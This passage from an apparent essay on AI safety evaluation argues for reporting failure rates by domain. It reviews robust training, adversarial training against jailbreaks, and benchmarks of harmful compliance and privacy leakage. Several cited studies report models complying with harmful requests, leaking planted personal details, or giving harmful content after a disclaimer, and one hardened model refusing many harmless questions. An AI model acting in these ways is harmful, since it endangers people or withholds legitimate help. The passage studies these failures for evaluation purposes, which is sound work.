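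Sagawa and colleagues also tested groups that only approximately matched the relevant ones. On CelebA, they replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% with the right groups but far above the 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups are imperfect, at least when a related attribute is available.

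### Choosing a model by its worst group

Later work made group DRO's advantage look smaller. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned ERM much more thoroughly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trying 50 combinations of settings on each dataset and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. ERM then reached 79.7% on the worst group of CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds. Much of the original difference between ERM and group DRO had come from the settings rather than the objective.

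Idrissi and colleagues also tried discarding data until every group was as small as the smallest. Across four datasets, the three above plus one of online comments, accuracy on the worst group averaged 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO, and each pass through the data took about a seventh as long as with group DRO. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, at 78.0% against 69.6% for the next best method. They suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI is too mild to justify discarding so much data.

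Their most useful result for reporting concerns how one picks the final model. The table shows average worst-group test accuracy over the four datasets.

| Training method | Model chosen by average validation accuracy | Model chosen by worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Choosing the model by its measured performance on the worst group adds about 15 points, while changing the training objective adds 7 or 8. Ordinary training with group measurements beats group DRO without them, which suggests that a developer with a limited labelling budget should label the evaluation data first. However, the figure used to choose the model is not a fair estimate of its risk, because the best of 50 runs will owe part of its result to luck. The published result should come from a third set of examples, as it does here.

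### Other shifts and other data

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In their main comparison the methods had no group labels, so group DRO treated each class of answer as a group. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 57.8% for training on the tail average.

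The gains depended on the kind of shift. Methods helped when the training data contained a misleading shortcut or when some classes were rare. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. The 20 methods brought little improvement when some kinds of input were rare. On the three datasets that test models on kinds of input absent from training, group DRO did no better than ERM, as the theory would suggest, averaging 46.2% against 46.5%.

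Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct. A model can detect more cases of disease in its worst group by raising more false alarms, and worst-group accuracy does not show this trade-off.

The most discouraging results come from hospital records. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, selecting models by their performance on the worst group, and five versions of DRO. With few exceptions,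 no alternative beat ordinary ERM overall, in the worst group or in any single group. When patients were grouped by age, DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

Part of the difficulty is that a group can have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict, even if the model fits it well. In the largest database, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. The study used cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and is naturally higher for less predictable outcomes. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. Plain group DRO therefore puts its weight on the oldest patients, whether or not this improves predictions for them. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline loss from each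 group's loss. That version did the least damage across age groups, but it did not reliably beat ERM either.

They conclude that improving predictions for a particular group may take more data from that group, or more informative measurements. They add that their large datasets and flexible models may have masked benefits that would appear with less data or more extreme imbalance. That seems a fair explanation of why their results differ from those on Waterbirds, where one group has 56 images and a shortcut leads to errors on that group.

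### Robust training of language models

These experiments used small networks that sort inputs into a few classes. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. One method, as Cao and colleagues note, is to reweight domains of text during training. Work on alignment has mostly used balls around the training distribution instead of named groups.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, applied a total-variation ball to the standard method for training language models on human preferences. In that method, a reward model learns which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high reward. For each small batch of comparisons, the robust version finds the worst-case weights within distance ρ of equal weights and takes a training step with them. The researchers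 trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark with four categories.

At ρ = 0.2, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9%. Reasoning improved from 66.8% to 71.4% and safety barely changed, but the weakest category, difficult chat comparisons, fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. This could happen because the method minimises the worst case over a ball of reweightings of the training comparisons, and the four categories were not used to define the ball. Larger radii lowered average accuracy, to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 the ball allows any weights, so each step depends on the single hardest comparison in the batch, which may just be mislabelled.

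Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version for a KL ball gives each comparison a weight that grows exponentially with its loss, and their version for a Wasserstein ball adds a penalty when the loss changes sharply with the input. In one experiment, they trained small models on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested them as the preferences shifted towards anger. Performance fell under ordinary DPO but stayed stable under the robust versions.

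They also ran six general ability tests, with mixed results. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the KL version with its stronger reweighting raised the weakest score, in mathematics, from 0.03 to 0.24, but lowered multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.34. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the Wasserstein version lowered the weakest score, again in mathematics, from 0.08 to 0.06. The paper's guarantees cover only a simple class of models whose preferences are linear in fixed features. Even for those, the proven bound on the error shrinks with sample size n as n^(−1/4), which is slower than the n^(−1/2) rate for ordinary DPO.

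Some researchers use groups, but rarely ones a customer would recognise as domains of use. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes *Group Robust Preference Optimization*, a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives more weight to groups of preference data with high loss and adjusts for group size. In *RobustDebias* (2026), the groups are sentences that mention gender, religion and similar subjects. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty. A model trained for its worst difficulty level could still give dangerous health advice, so "trained with group DRO" means little unless the developer also lists the groups.

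*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a safety evaluation. Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. The methods the paper builds on create attacks with little compute by altering the numerical representation of a harmful prompt, then minimise the average loss over the attacked examples. Zhang and colleagues replaced that average with the worst case over a KL ball, which gives more weight to the attacks that still succeed. They tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, presented plainly, in jailbreaks written by people and through two kinds of automated attack.

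Here the worst results on held-out requests usually improved. The highest of the four attack success rates was lower for the robust model than for its counterpart trained on the average in 14 of 16 comparisons, and in the other two the counterpart's highest rate was already zero. The largest drop was on Mistral-7B, where the highest rate fell from 67.5% to 32.5% and the average from 44.1% to 20.6%. With only 40 requests, small differences mean little, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

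Some of the gains came with a loss of usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, one robust version cut the highest attack rate from 30% to 17.5%, but its score on 40 harmless questions fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The researchers caution that emphasising the hardest known attacks does not guarantee resistance to substantially different ones.

Another version of the same model shows why the whole list of results is useful. Its average attack success rate fell from 22.6% to 19.8%, and its highest rate fell from 30% to 24%, but the success rate of jailbreaks written by people rose from 13% to 24%. A developer who published only the average and the worst case would have reported two improvements, misleading a customer worried about ordinary people copying jailbreaks from the internet.

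## Does the worst-group guarantee justify reporting results by domain?

Every model has a domain risk vector, whatever loss its developer trained it to minimise. The case for publishing that vector therefore doesn't depend on how well group DRO works as a training method, and the poor results on hospital records don't weaken it. The only part of the theory it relies on is that the worst mixture of named groups is always a single group. Sagawa and colleagues used this fact to train classifiers, but using it to interpret a safety evaluation requires four premises.

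### The four premises

1. Every deployment is a mixture of the reported domains.
2. Each domain is the same inside during deployment as it was in the test.
3. Losses in different domains are comparable, so one unit of loss means the same in each.
4. The tests estimate the risk in each domain accurately.

If all four hold, the domain risk vector gives the risk of every deployment, and its largest entry is an upper bound on them all.

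The inference is valid. By premise 1, a deployment has the distribution Q = Σ q_d Q_d, for some shares q_d that add up to one. By premise 2, each Q_d is the distribution P_d that the testers sampled. The expected loss on a mixture is the weighted sum of the expected losses on its parts, so the deployment's risk is Σ q_d r_d. By premise 4, a reader can use the published figures for r_d, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The arithmetic doesn't use premise 3, but without it the result has no clear meaning, because a total that combines rude replies with working instructions for a weapon is a poor measure of danger.

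Small departures from premises 1, 2 and 4 do limited damage. Suppose that a share u of a deployment's use falls outside the reported domains, that the risk inside any domain differs by at most δ between test and use, and that the published figures are wrong by at most ε. If M is the largest published figure, then

deployment risk ≤ (1 − u)(M + δ + ε) + u,

because a weighted average of errors is no larger than the largest error, and untested use can fail at most 100% of the time. For the invented assistant, M is 20%. With u = 5%, δ = 3 points and ε = 2 points, the bound is 0.95 × 25% + 5% = 28.75%. The theory sets no limit on u, δ or ε, so their size in practice is a question for evidence.

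The argument supports publishing the whole vector much more strongly than publishing the maximum alone. The maximum is the exact risk for a customer who uses the invented assistant only for web tasks, but it is more than eight times the clinic's risk of 2.4% and fifty times the risk for a customer who only writes code. No less informative report could serve every possible deployer, because one that uses the assistant only for coding needs the coding risk, one that uses it only for health advice needs the health risk, and so on for each domain.

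Publishing the average and the maximum together is not enough either. In one of the adversarial training runs on Zephyr-7B, both figures improved while human-written jailbreaks succeeded more often.

A single model's results can also differ greatly from one use to another. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested whether models would give away personal details planted in legal and medical documents, using six kinds of request. GPT-5 withheld the details 52.5% of the time overall. It leaked nothing when the request looked like a database query, but it leaked the details in 93.4% of cases when asked to paraphrase a record. The overall figure would badly mislead both a firm that paraphrases patient records and a firm that answers database queries.

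### When an average misleads

There is an exact formula for how far a reported average is from a deployer's own risk. Let p be the evaluation mix behind the average and q the deployment mix. The weight ratio w_d = q_d/p_d is the number of times larger a domain's share is in the deployment than in the evaluation. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe shifts in the same way, with weights that average 1 under the reference distribution. The derivation of the chi-squared bound reached the formula just before applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with u_d in place of w_d − 1:

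R(q) − R(p) = Σ p_d (w_d − 1)(r_d − R(p)).

Because the weight ratios average 1, this sum is by definition the covariance between the weight ratio and the domain risk under the evaluation mix:

R(q) − R(p) = Cov_p(q/p, r).

The average understates the risk for a deployer who uses the riskier domains more, and overstates it for one who uses the safer domains more. Like the chi-squared distance, the formula requires the evaluation to include every domain in the deployment.

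The table works through the sum for the clinic and the browser-agent firm, assuming that the evaluation mix matches the assistant's overall use. Entries are rounded, and all except the weight ratios are in percentage points.

| Domain | Risk minus average | Clinic's weight ratio | Clinic's contribution | Firm's weight ratio | Firm's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.98 | 0 | +0.49 | 0.2 | +0.39 |
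| Writing | −0.78 | 0 | +0.23 | 0 | +0.23 |
| Health advice | +0.62 | 7.5 | +0.48 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Low-resource languages | +4.62 | 1.7 | +0.18 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Web tasks | +18.62 | 0 | −0.37 | 45 | +16.39 |
| **Deployer's risk minus average** | | | **+1.02** | | **+16.66** |

Almost all of the firm's excess risk comes from its web tasks. Nearly half of the clinic's excess risk comes from doing no coding, because coding is the safest domain and makes up half of the reported average.

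The covariance is zero if the risks are equal in all domains, if the deployment mix matches the evaluation mix, or if the two mixes differ in a way that is uncorrelated with risk. For example, a customer who uses the assistant 44% for writing and 56% for health advice has a risk of 1.38%, exactly the reported average, although this mix is very different from the assistant's overall use. The match is a coincidence that the customer could not discover from the average. Checking for equal risks requires the vector of domain risks, checking for equal mixes requires both mixes, and checking for zero correlation requires all three.

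Models with similar overall rates of unsafe responses can have very different rates in individual domains. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chinese and American models on 3,489 harmful prompts in 84 narrow categories, each with its own marking criteria. Three of the models, MiniMax-M3, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had overall unsafe response rates between 18.6% and 20.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of the three on suicide and self-harm, 20.1% against 13.0% for Kimi-K2.6, but the lowest on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Within that last category, rates for radiological and nuclear prompts ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Chance probably accounts for part of that range, because categories at this level average only about 100 prompts and the researchers picked out the ones where the models differed most.

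Differences between models can also be lost when results are averaged over a domain. In the same study, the three models were within 0.3 percentage points of one another on crime and violence, but they differed by 8.3 points on the animal welfare prompts in that category. A domain's risk is itself an average over the topics the testers put in it, so the covariance formula applies there too. Reporting by domain reduces the problem only to the extent that the domains separate safer uses from riskier ones.

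### A regression that the average hides

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant releases an update that halves the failure rates in coding and writing, to 0.2% and 0.3%, and raises the rate in web tasks from 20% to 26%. The rates in the other two domains do not change. The average failure rate is now 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.36 + 0.52 = 1.31%, down from 1.38%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
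|---|---|---|
| Reported average | 1.38% | 1.31% |
| Deployer with only coding | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Clinic | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Browser-agent firm | 18.04% | 23.42% |
| Worst-domain risk | 20% | 26% |

The developer could truthfully announce that its average failure rate had fallen by 5%, but the browser-agent firm would see about 30% more failures. Any deployer for whom web tasks are more than 4.8% of use is worse off, whatever its other uses. Its failure rate rises by 6 points on web tasks and falls by at most 0.3 points on other conversations, when all of them are writing. At a 4.8% web share, the loss (6 × 4.8%) and the maximum gain (0.3 × 95.2%) are about equal. The average also gives very little protection against larger regressions, because web tasks have a weight of only 2%. Web-task failures could have risen to 29.5% before the average went up.

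If all failures are equally bad and the mix of tasks stays the same, the update is an improvement for the developer's customers as a whole, because failures fall from 138,000 to 131,000 in 10 million conversations. But if web tasks grow from 2% to just over 3% of use at the expense of coding, the updated model causes more failures than the old one would. A developer that expects its agent business to grow should therefore reject this update even if it cares only about the total number of failures.

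Google's Gemma-3 open models provide a real case with a different cause. Deniz and colleagues compared the models' scores on an existing safety leaderboard with their scores on newly written harmful prompts. The 27-billion-parameter version scored only 1.1 points below the 1-billion-parameter version on the leaderboard, but 8.3 points below it on the new prompts (85.5% against 93.8%). They attribute this to saturation, meaning that most models already score so well on the old tests that there is little room for scores to differ. The larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. Splitting the old test into domains would not have exposed the gap between the two models if every domain was equally saturated.

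### Failures of different severity

Premise 3 fails most obviously when failures differ in severity. Suppose the invented assistant's average failure in health advice does 20 times as much harm as its average failure in web tasks. If an average web-task failure counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 100 × 2% × 20 = 40 units per hundred health conversations and 20 units per hundred web tasks, so health advice becomes the worst domain. Health advice ranks worse than web tasks whenever its average failure is more than ten times as harmful, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

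A developer can publish useful figures without settling that disagreement by reporting how often failures of each severity occur in each domain. If r_{d,s} is the rate of failures of severity s in domain d, and h_s is the harm a reader assigns to that severity, then the expected harm in the domain is Σ_s h_s r_{d,s}. Readers who disagree about h_s can still use the same figures.

OpenAI researchers did something like this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), though they split the results by the user's intent and not by domain. They had a reasoning model grade unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high, according to the severity of the content and the likelihood of real harm. Models trained to redirect dangerous requests or keep their answers general failed less often, and the harm from their failures was usually less severe. A failure rate would have shown only the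 first improvement. Four levels are still coarse, since advice that could kill one patient and advice that could start an epidemic would presumably both count as high. It therefore seems better to report possible catastrophes separately than to combine them with other results.

Losses can also be incomparable because they measure different behaviour. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models that advise industrial operators, gives the example of two systems with the same total score. One is poorly calibrated when its evidence is degraded, which is a safety problem. The other often recommends an acceptable action instead of the most useful one, which has little effect on safety.

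Deniz and colleagues found such mixing in aiXamine, the leaderboard they studied. Its safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measure whether a classifier flags harmful language in the model's output. They compared the leaderboard's ranking with the ranking on their new prompts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was −0.016 for the average of all nine tests and 0.670 for the seven refusal tests alone. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other, so averaging the two kinds lost most of the information in both.

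However, the refusal tests had an advantage in predicting these results because the new prompts also measure refusal. And on HELM Safety, a separate leaderboard with ten models in common, the overall average agreed with the new ranking slightly better than the refusal tests did (0.600 against 0.511), so mixing different measures evidently doesn't always ruin a ranking.

Even for a single behaviour, the worst group can depend on the loss. In the largest hospital database that Pfohl and colleagues used, the cross-entropy loss for predicting deaths was, with few exceptions, higher in groups with higher death rates, so young patients appeared well served. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. It was 0.73 for patients aged 18 to 29 and for those aged 75 to 89, and 0.89 for those aged 30 to 44. By this measure the youngest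 group was tied for worst, although its estimate is uncertain because few young patients died.

When losses are not comparable across domains, neither their maximum nor their average has a clear meaning, but each entry of the vector still does. A clinic that uses the assistant only for health advice can compare health failure rates across models or over time without deciding how bad a health failure is relative to a coding error.

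### Hard domains and minimax regret

Some domains may be difficult for every system. A developer whose assistant fails on 20% of web tasks might object that the best possible assistant would fail on 18%, and that judging models by their worst domain diverts effort from places where improvement is possible. Agarwal and Zhang give this idea a precise form. The regret of a model f on a distribution P is its risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the family could achieve there:

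Regret_P(f) = R_P(f) − min over f′ of R_P(f′).

Minimax regret optimisation chooses the model whose largest regret over the ambiguity set is smallest.

They show with a small example that this can lead to a different choice from DRO. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A statistician must estimate both means with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

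| Estimate | Risk on the constant | Risk on the coin | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The coin's randomness adds 0.25 to the risk of any estimate. DRO selects 0.6 over 0.3 because 0.6 has a slightly lower risk on the coin, even though it is a very poor estimate of the constant. Minimax regret subtracts the unavoidable 0.25 and so selects 0.3.

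Agarwal and Zhang point out that regret can also give the worse answer. In another of their examples, one model has a risk of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second, while an alternative has a risk very slightly above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The lowest achievable risks are 0 and 0.4, so the first model's regret is 0.5 on both distributions, and the alternative's worst regret is very slightly above 0.5. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model because of a negligible difference in worst-case regret. DRO selects the alternative, which Agarwal and Zhang think is arguably the right choice.

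In practice, nobody knows the lowest achievable risk for each distribution. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) estimates it by training an extra model for each distribution alongside the main one, but its guarantees require convex risks. Doing the same for a general-purpose assistant would mean building the best possible system for each domain just to estimate the lowest achievable risk there.

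Published domain results would make regret easier to estimate. If several developers report on the same domains, the lowest published failure rate in each shows that a rate at least that low is achievable. Suppose the best competitors of the invented assistant fail on 18% of web tasks and on 1% of chats in low-resource languages. The assistant is then 2 points behind on web tasks, its worst domain, and 5 points behind in low-resource languages, so its developer has good reason to work on the languages first. True regret could be larger in both domains, since the best competitor may be far from the best possible system.

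The right measure for a deployer is the total failure rate, not regret, because the browser-agent firm's customers suffer from all the failures, including those that no developer could have prevented. A firm deciding whether to give any assistant access to its customers' accounts needs to know the 20% failure rate, because if even the best system fails that often, the right decision may be to use none.

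### Total harm and the worst-off domain

Philosophers and economists have argued for half a century about how much weight the worst case deserves. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls proposed that people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it would use maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone offered a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane there might crash, however unlikely that is. Harsanyi thought people should instead maximise expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability.

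Harsanyi made the same complaint about maximin as a moral rule. Under maximin, a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients would have to give it to the one who is also dying of cancer, rather than the one it would restore to full health. Rawls answered that his principle was meant for the basic structure of society, not for small cases. Harsanyi pointed out that the same choice arises when a country allocates medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients.

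The developer of the invented assistant could face a similar choice. Suppose it has enough staff to cut either web-task failures from 20% to 15% or health failures from 2% to 1%. Under the current mix, the web-task option lowers the average by 0.10 points and the health option lowers it by 0.12. Someone who judges by the worst domain would choose the web-task option, while someone who counts total failures would choose the health option.

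Harsanyi's criticism applies to that decision, but much less to the use of worst-domain risk as a bound. The worst-domain risk is an average over all the conversations in a domain, good and bad, not a worst outcome like the plane crash. For a customer with only web tasks, 20% is the expected loss that Harsanyi would want the customer to consider. His criticism applies more strongly to a developer that treats this customer as certain to appear. If the developer can assign probabilities to different deployment mixes, it can take an expectation over them. Because R(q) is linear in the shares, the expected risk equals the risk under the expected mix, which the developer can calculate from the domain risk vector and a forecast of the mix.

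The moral case for attending to the worst-off domain is a separate matter. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he later accepted that the choice rule alone could not justify his principle of economic justice, and he relied mainly on reciprocity, the idea that better-off people should not gain at the expense of the worse-off.

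Li, Namkoong and Xia present their worst-case subpopulation measure as an application of Rawls's theory, with the loss as the resource to be distributed. This makes sense for groups of people. Speakers of low-resource languages, for instance, could fairly complain if an update made the assistant more dangerous for them in order to improve it for English speakers. It makes less sense for web tasks, because the people who use the assistant for those tasks may also benefit from better coding.

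Both sides need results by domain. A follower of Harsanyi has to multiply each domain's risk by its share and its severity, and a follower of Rawls has to know who is worst off. Harsanyi accepted that maximin can be a reasonable approximation in practice, partly because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people's gains and losses. It may be reasonable for a similar reason when a regulator knows neither the severities nor the future mix of domains.

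### Levelling down and progress elsewhere

A developer that tries only to lower the highest failure rate can greatly increase failures in other domains. If an update lowers web-task failures from 20% to 19.5% but raises coding failures from 0.4% to 10%, the worst-domain risk falls even though the average more than quadruples, to 6.17%.

Researchers on fairness in machine learning call a related problem levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise methods that achieve equality by making a system worse for the groups it serves well, with no benefit to anyone else. They trace the problem to measuring fairness by the gaps between groups. A developer could close every gap in the invented assistant's results by making it fail 20% of the time in all five domains. The worst-domain risk would still be 20%, so judging the assistant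 by that figure would neither reward nor penalise the change.

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes extending the worst-group criterion to the other groups. Among the models with the lowest possible error in their worst group, it selects those with the lowest error in their second-worst group, then in their third-worst, and so on. Progress outside the worst domain counts only as a tie-breaker, and measured failure rates almost never tie exactly. A model that fails on 19.9% of web tasks and 15% of all other tasks would therefore rank above one that fails on 20% of web tasks and no others.

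Allowing some tolerance for near-ties creates its own problem, which Diana and colleagues illustrate with three groups. One model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the other has rates of just over 50%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule requires the first model. With even a slight tolerance in the worst group's error rate, the rule also allows picking one of the two models at random for each case, which lowers the second-highest error rate from 50% to 25% but raises the lowest from 0% to 25%. A tiny error in estimating the worst group's error rate can therefore greatly change the rates for the other groups. Diana and colleagues devised a more careful definition to avoid this.

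A simpler approach is to set a minimum acceptable level of performance for every group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest and call levelling up. Rawls discussed a similar compromise, restricted utility, in which society guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximises the average. He rejected it because the people at the minimum could still lose out for the benefit of those above them. The compromise looks attractive for safety results. A developer could set a maximum failure rate for each domain, strict where failures are severe, and then pick the model with the lowest average failure rate among those that pass. A 22% ceiling on web tasks would have blocked the update that raised their failure rate to 26%, and a 1% ceiling on coding would have blocked the one that raised coding failures to 10%. Someone still has to choose the ceilings, and they are enforceable only if the developer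 measures every domain.

### The case for one number

A single number makes comparison easy. With five domains, each of two models will often be better in at least one. If each domain were equally likely to favour either model, independently of the others, one model would be better in all five in only 2 of the 32 possible outcomes. In the other 30, a buyer with no clear idea of how it will use the model cannot rank the two without weighting the domains. Few people outside the field will read a table of 84 categories.

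A single number may also be a better deterrent. A regulator can attach a penalty to a threshold, and journalists can report that a company's score has fallen. With a long list of results, a company can advertise the favourable ones. But the threshold is hard to choose. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, defines a safety score as the share of prompts that receive a safe response, and lets testers split it by risk category or severity. It treats the passing score as an open question and suggests using the first results as a baseline for improvement. It also warns that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a poor one does not prove an application unsafe to deploy.

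The formula used to calculate a single score also matters. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) offers a composite score for readers who want one number, and describes its faults. The score is the geometric mean of four measures, each rescaled so that the best of the twelve models tested gets 100 and the worst gets 0. A zero on any measure makes the composite zero, as happened to one small model. Two of the four measures have a correlation of 0.996, so the composite in effect counts the same thing twice. Because the scale depends on which models are compared, adding a thirteenth could change a model's score even if its behaviour stayed the same.

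Publishing results by domain has drawbacks. Measuring each of five domains as precisely as one overall average takes roughly five times as many prompts, and hiring expert graders for some domains adds further expense. A list of weak domains could help attackers decide where to concentrate, which is a good reason to share the most dangerous results only with auditors or governments. Developers may also train their models to do well on the listed domains and neglect the rest, although a single average gives them an incentive to neglect all but the largest domains.

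Even with these drawbacks, a developer can publish the full vector and put one number at the top for readers in a hurry, as long as it also states the weights. Readers can calculate an average, a maximum or a count of ceilings passed from the vector, but they can't recover the vector from any of these summaries. The developer doesn't need to reveal how its customers use the product, because each deployer can supply its own mix of uses.

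## Evidence that averages conceal failures in particular domains

If a model fails at the same rate in every domain, its average failure rate is accurate for every deployer, because changing the mix of domains doesn't change the average. Several recent studies suggest that most real models' failure rates differ widely between domains, although some of the reported differences come partly from how the researchers built the tests.

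### Seven kinds of harmful request

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 20 scenarios in each of seven domains of harmful activity. Each model received every scenario three times as a request to analyse the harm and three times as a request for help in causing it, for a total of 4,200 responses. Gemma 3, a language model, scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmful guidance. The compliance rate is the share of responses to requests for help that scored 3 or more, and the stricter rate counts only scores of 4 or 5. Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant.

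| Domain | Open models (95% interval) | Lowest and highest subdomain | Open models, stricter rate | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% (10.0–20.0) | 3.3%, 46.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% (15.0–28.7) | 0.0%, 38.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% (17.7–32.0) | 3.3%, 66.7% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% (18.3–32.0) | 3.3%, 46.7% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
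| Labour exploitation | 49.7% (41.0–58.3) | 0.0%, 84.4% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% (61.7–77.3) | 36.7%, 86.7% | 21.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% (79.7–91.3) | 73.3%, 93.3% | 56.7% | 9.4% |
| **Average** | **41.6%** | | **14.2%** | **4.7%** |

The average compliance rate for the open models was 41.6%, and no domain's rate was within 8 points of it. The averages for individual models are not much more informative. Llama 3.3 had the lowest average, 16.0%, but it complied with 51.7% of the surveillance requests and none of the environmental crime requests. Mistral Nemo had the highest, 57.4%, with rates from 26.7% on trafficking to 100% on surveillance. Llama 3.3 was more compliant on surveillance than Mistral Nemo was on trafficking.

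The averages were useful for ranking the models. The rank correlation between the models' order in one domain and in another averaged 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order. Someone choosing among these five models could reasonably start with the average, but it would be a poor guide to how often the chosen model would comply.

Domain accounted for 36% of the variation in Bugaud's results and model for 15%. Differences between scenarios in the same domain accounted for another 26%, which a report by domain would not show. The widest gap between scenarios was in labour exploitation, where compliance ranged from 0% on exploiting migrants to 84.4% on monitoring workers. These extremes rest on few responses, since each scenario produced only 15 requests for help across the five models. Comparing the highest and lowest of many small groups also exaggerates the true gap.

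Bugaud chose the seven domains to expose differences of this kind. They range from activities with dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies to activities with neither, so the 71-point span is not an estimate of how much safety varies across domains in general. Requests in the two most permissive domains also tended to present the harm as an engineering task, which may explain part of the difference. Disagreement about what counts as unsafe may explain another part. The scenarios reflect US law, under which much surveillance is legal, and a developer may have decided to allow some requests that Bugaud counts as harmful.

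The scoring has weaknesses too. Gemma 3 was both the judge and one of the five models tested, and no person checked its scores. A second model, Llama 3.3, agreed with it about compliance on 95% of a sample of 140 responses, but the two could make the same mistakes. The threshold also has a large effect on the results in some domains. Under the stricter rate, labour exploitation falls from 49.7% to 5.7%, below election manipulation, while surveillance is still by far the highest at 56.7%.

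The closed models complied much less often. Their average rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1, whose average again did not match its rate in any domain. GPT-4.1 complied with no requests in four domains, with 18.3% in labour exploitation, and with 35.0% in both scientific fraud and surveillance. These rates apply to the whole product, including Copilot's instructions and filters. The filters blocked so many of the prompts to GPT-5.2 that some of its rates are based on as few as four scenarios.

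### Twenty models in ten domains

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) covers a broader range of domains and milder offences. Contreras works for Aymara, the startup whose evaluation tool generated the prompts and scored the responses. Aymara has an interest in showing that customers need tests tailored to their own domains.

The tool generated 25 prompts for each of ten written policies. Contreras discarded 24 of the 250 prompts because the tool scored the responses to them inconsistently, which left 4,520 responses. One person checked 226 of these responses without knowing the tool's scores and agreed with the scores on 93%.

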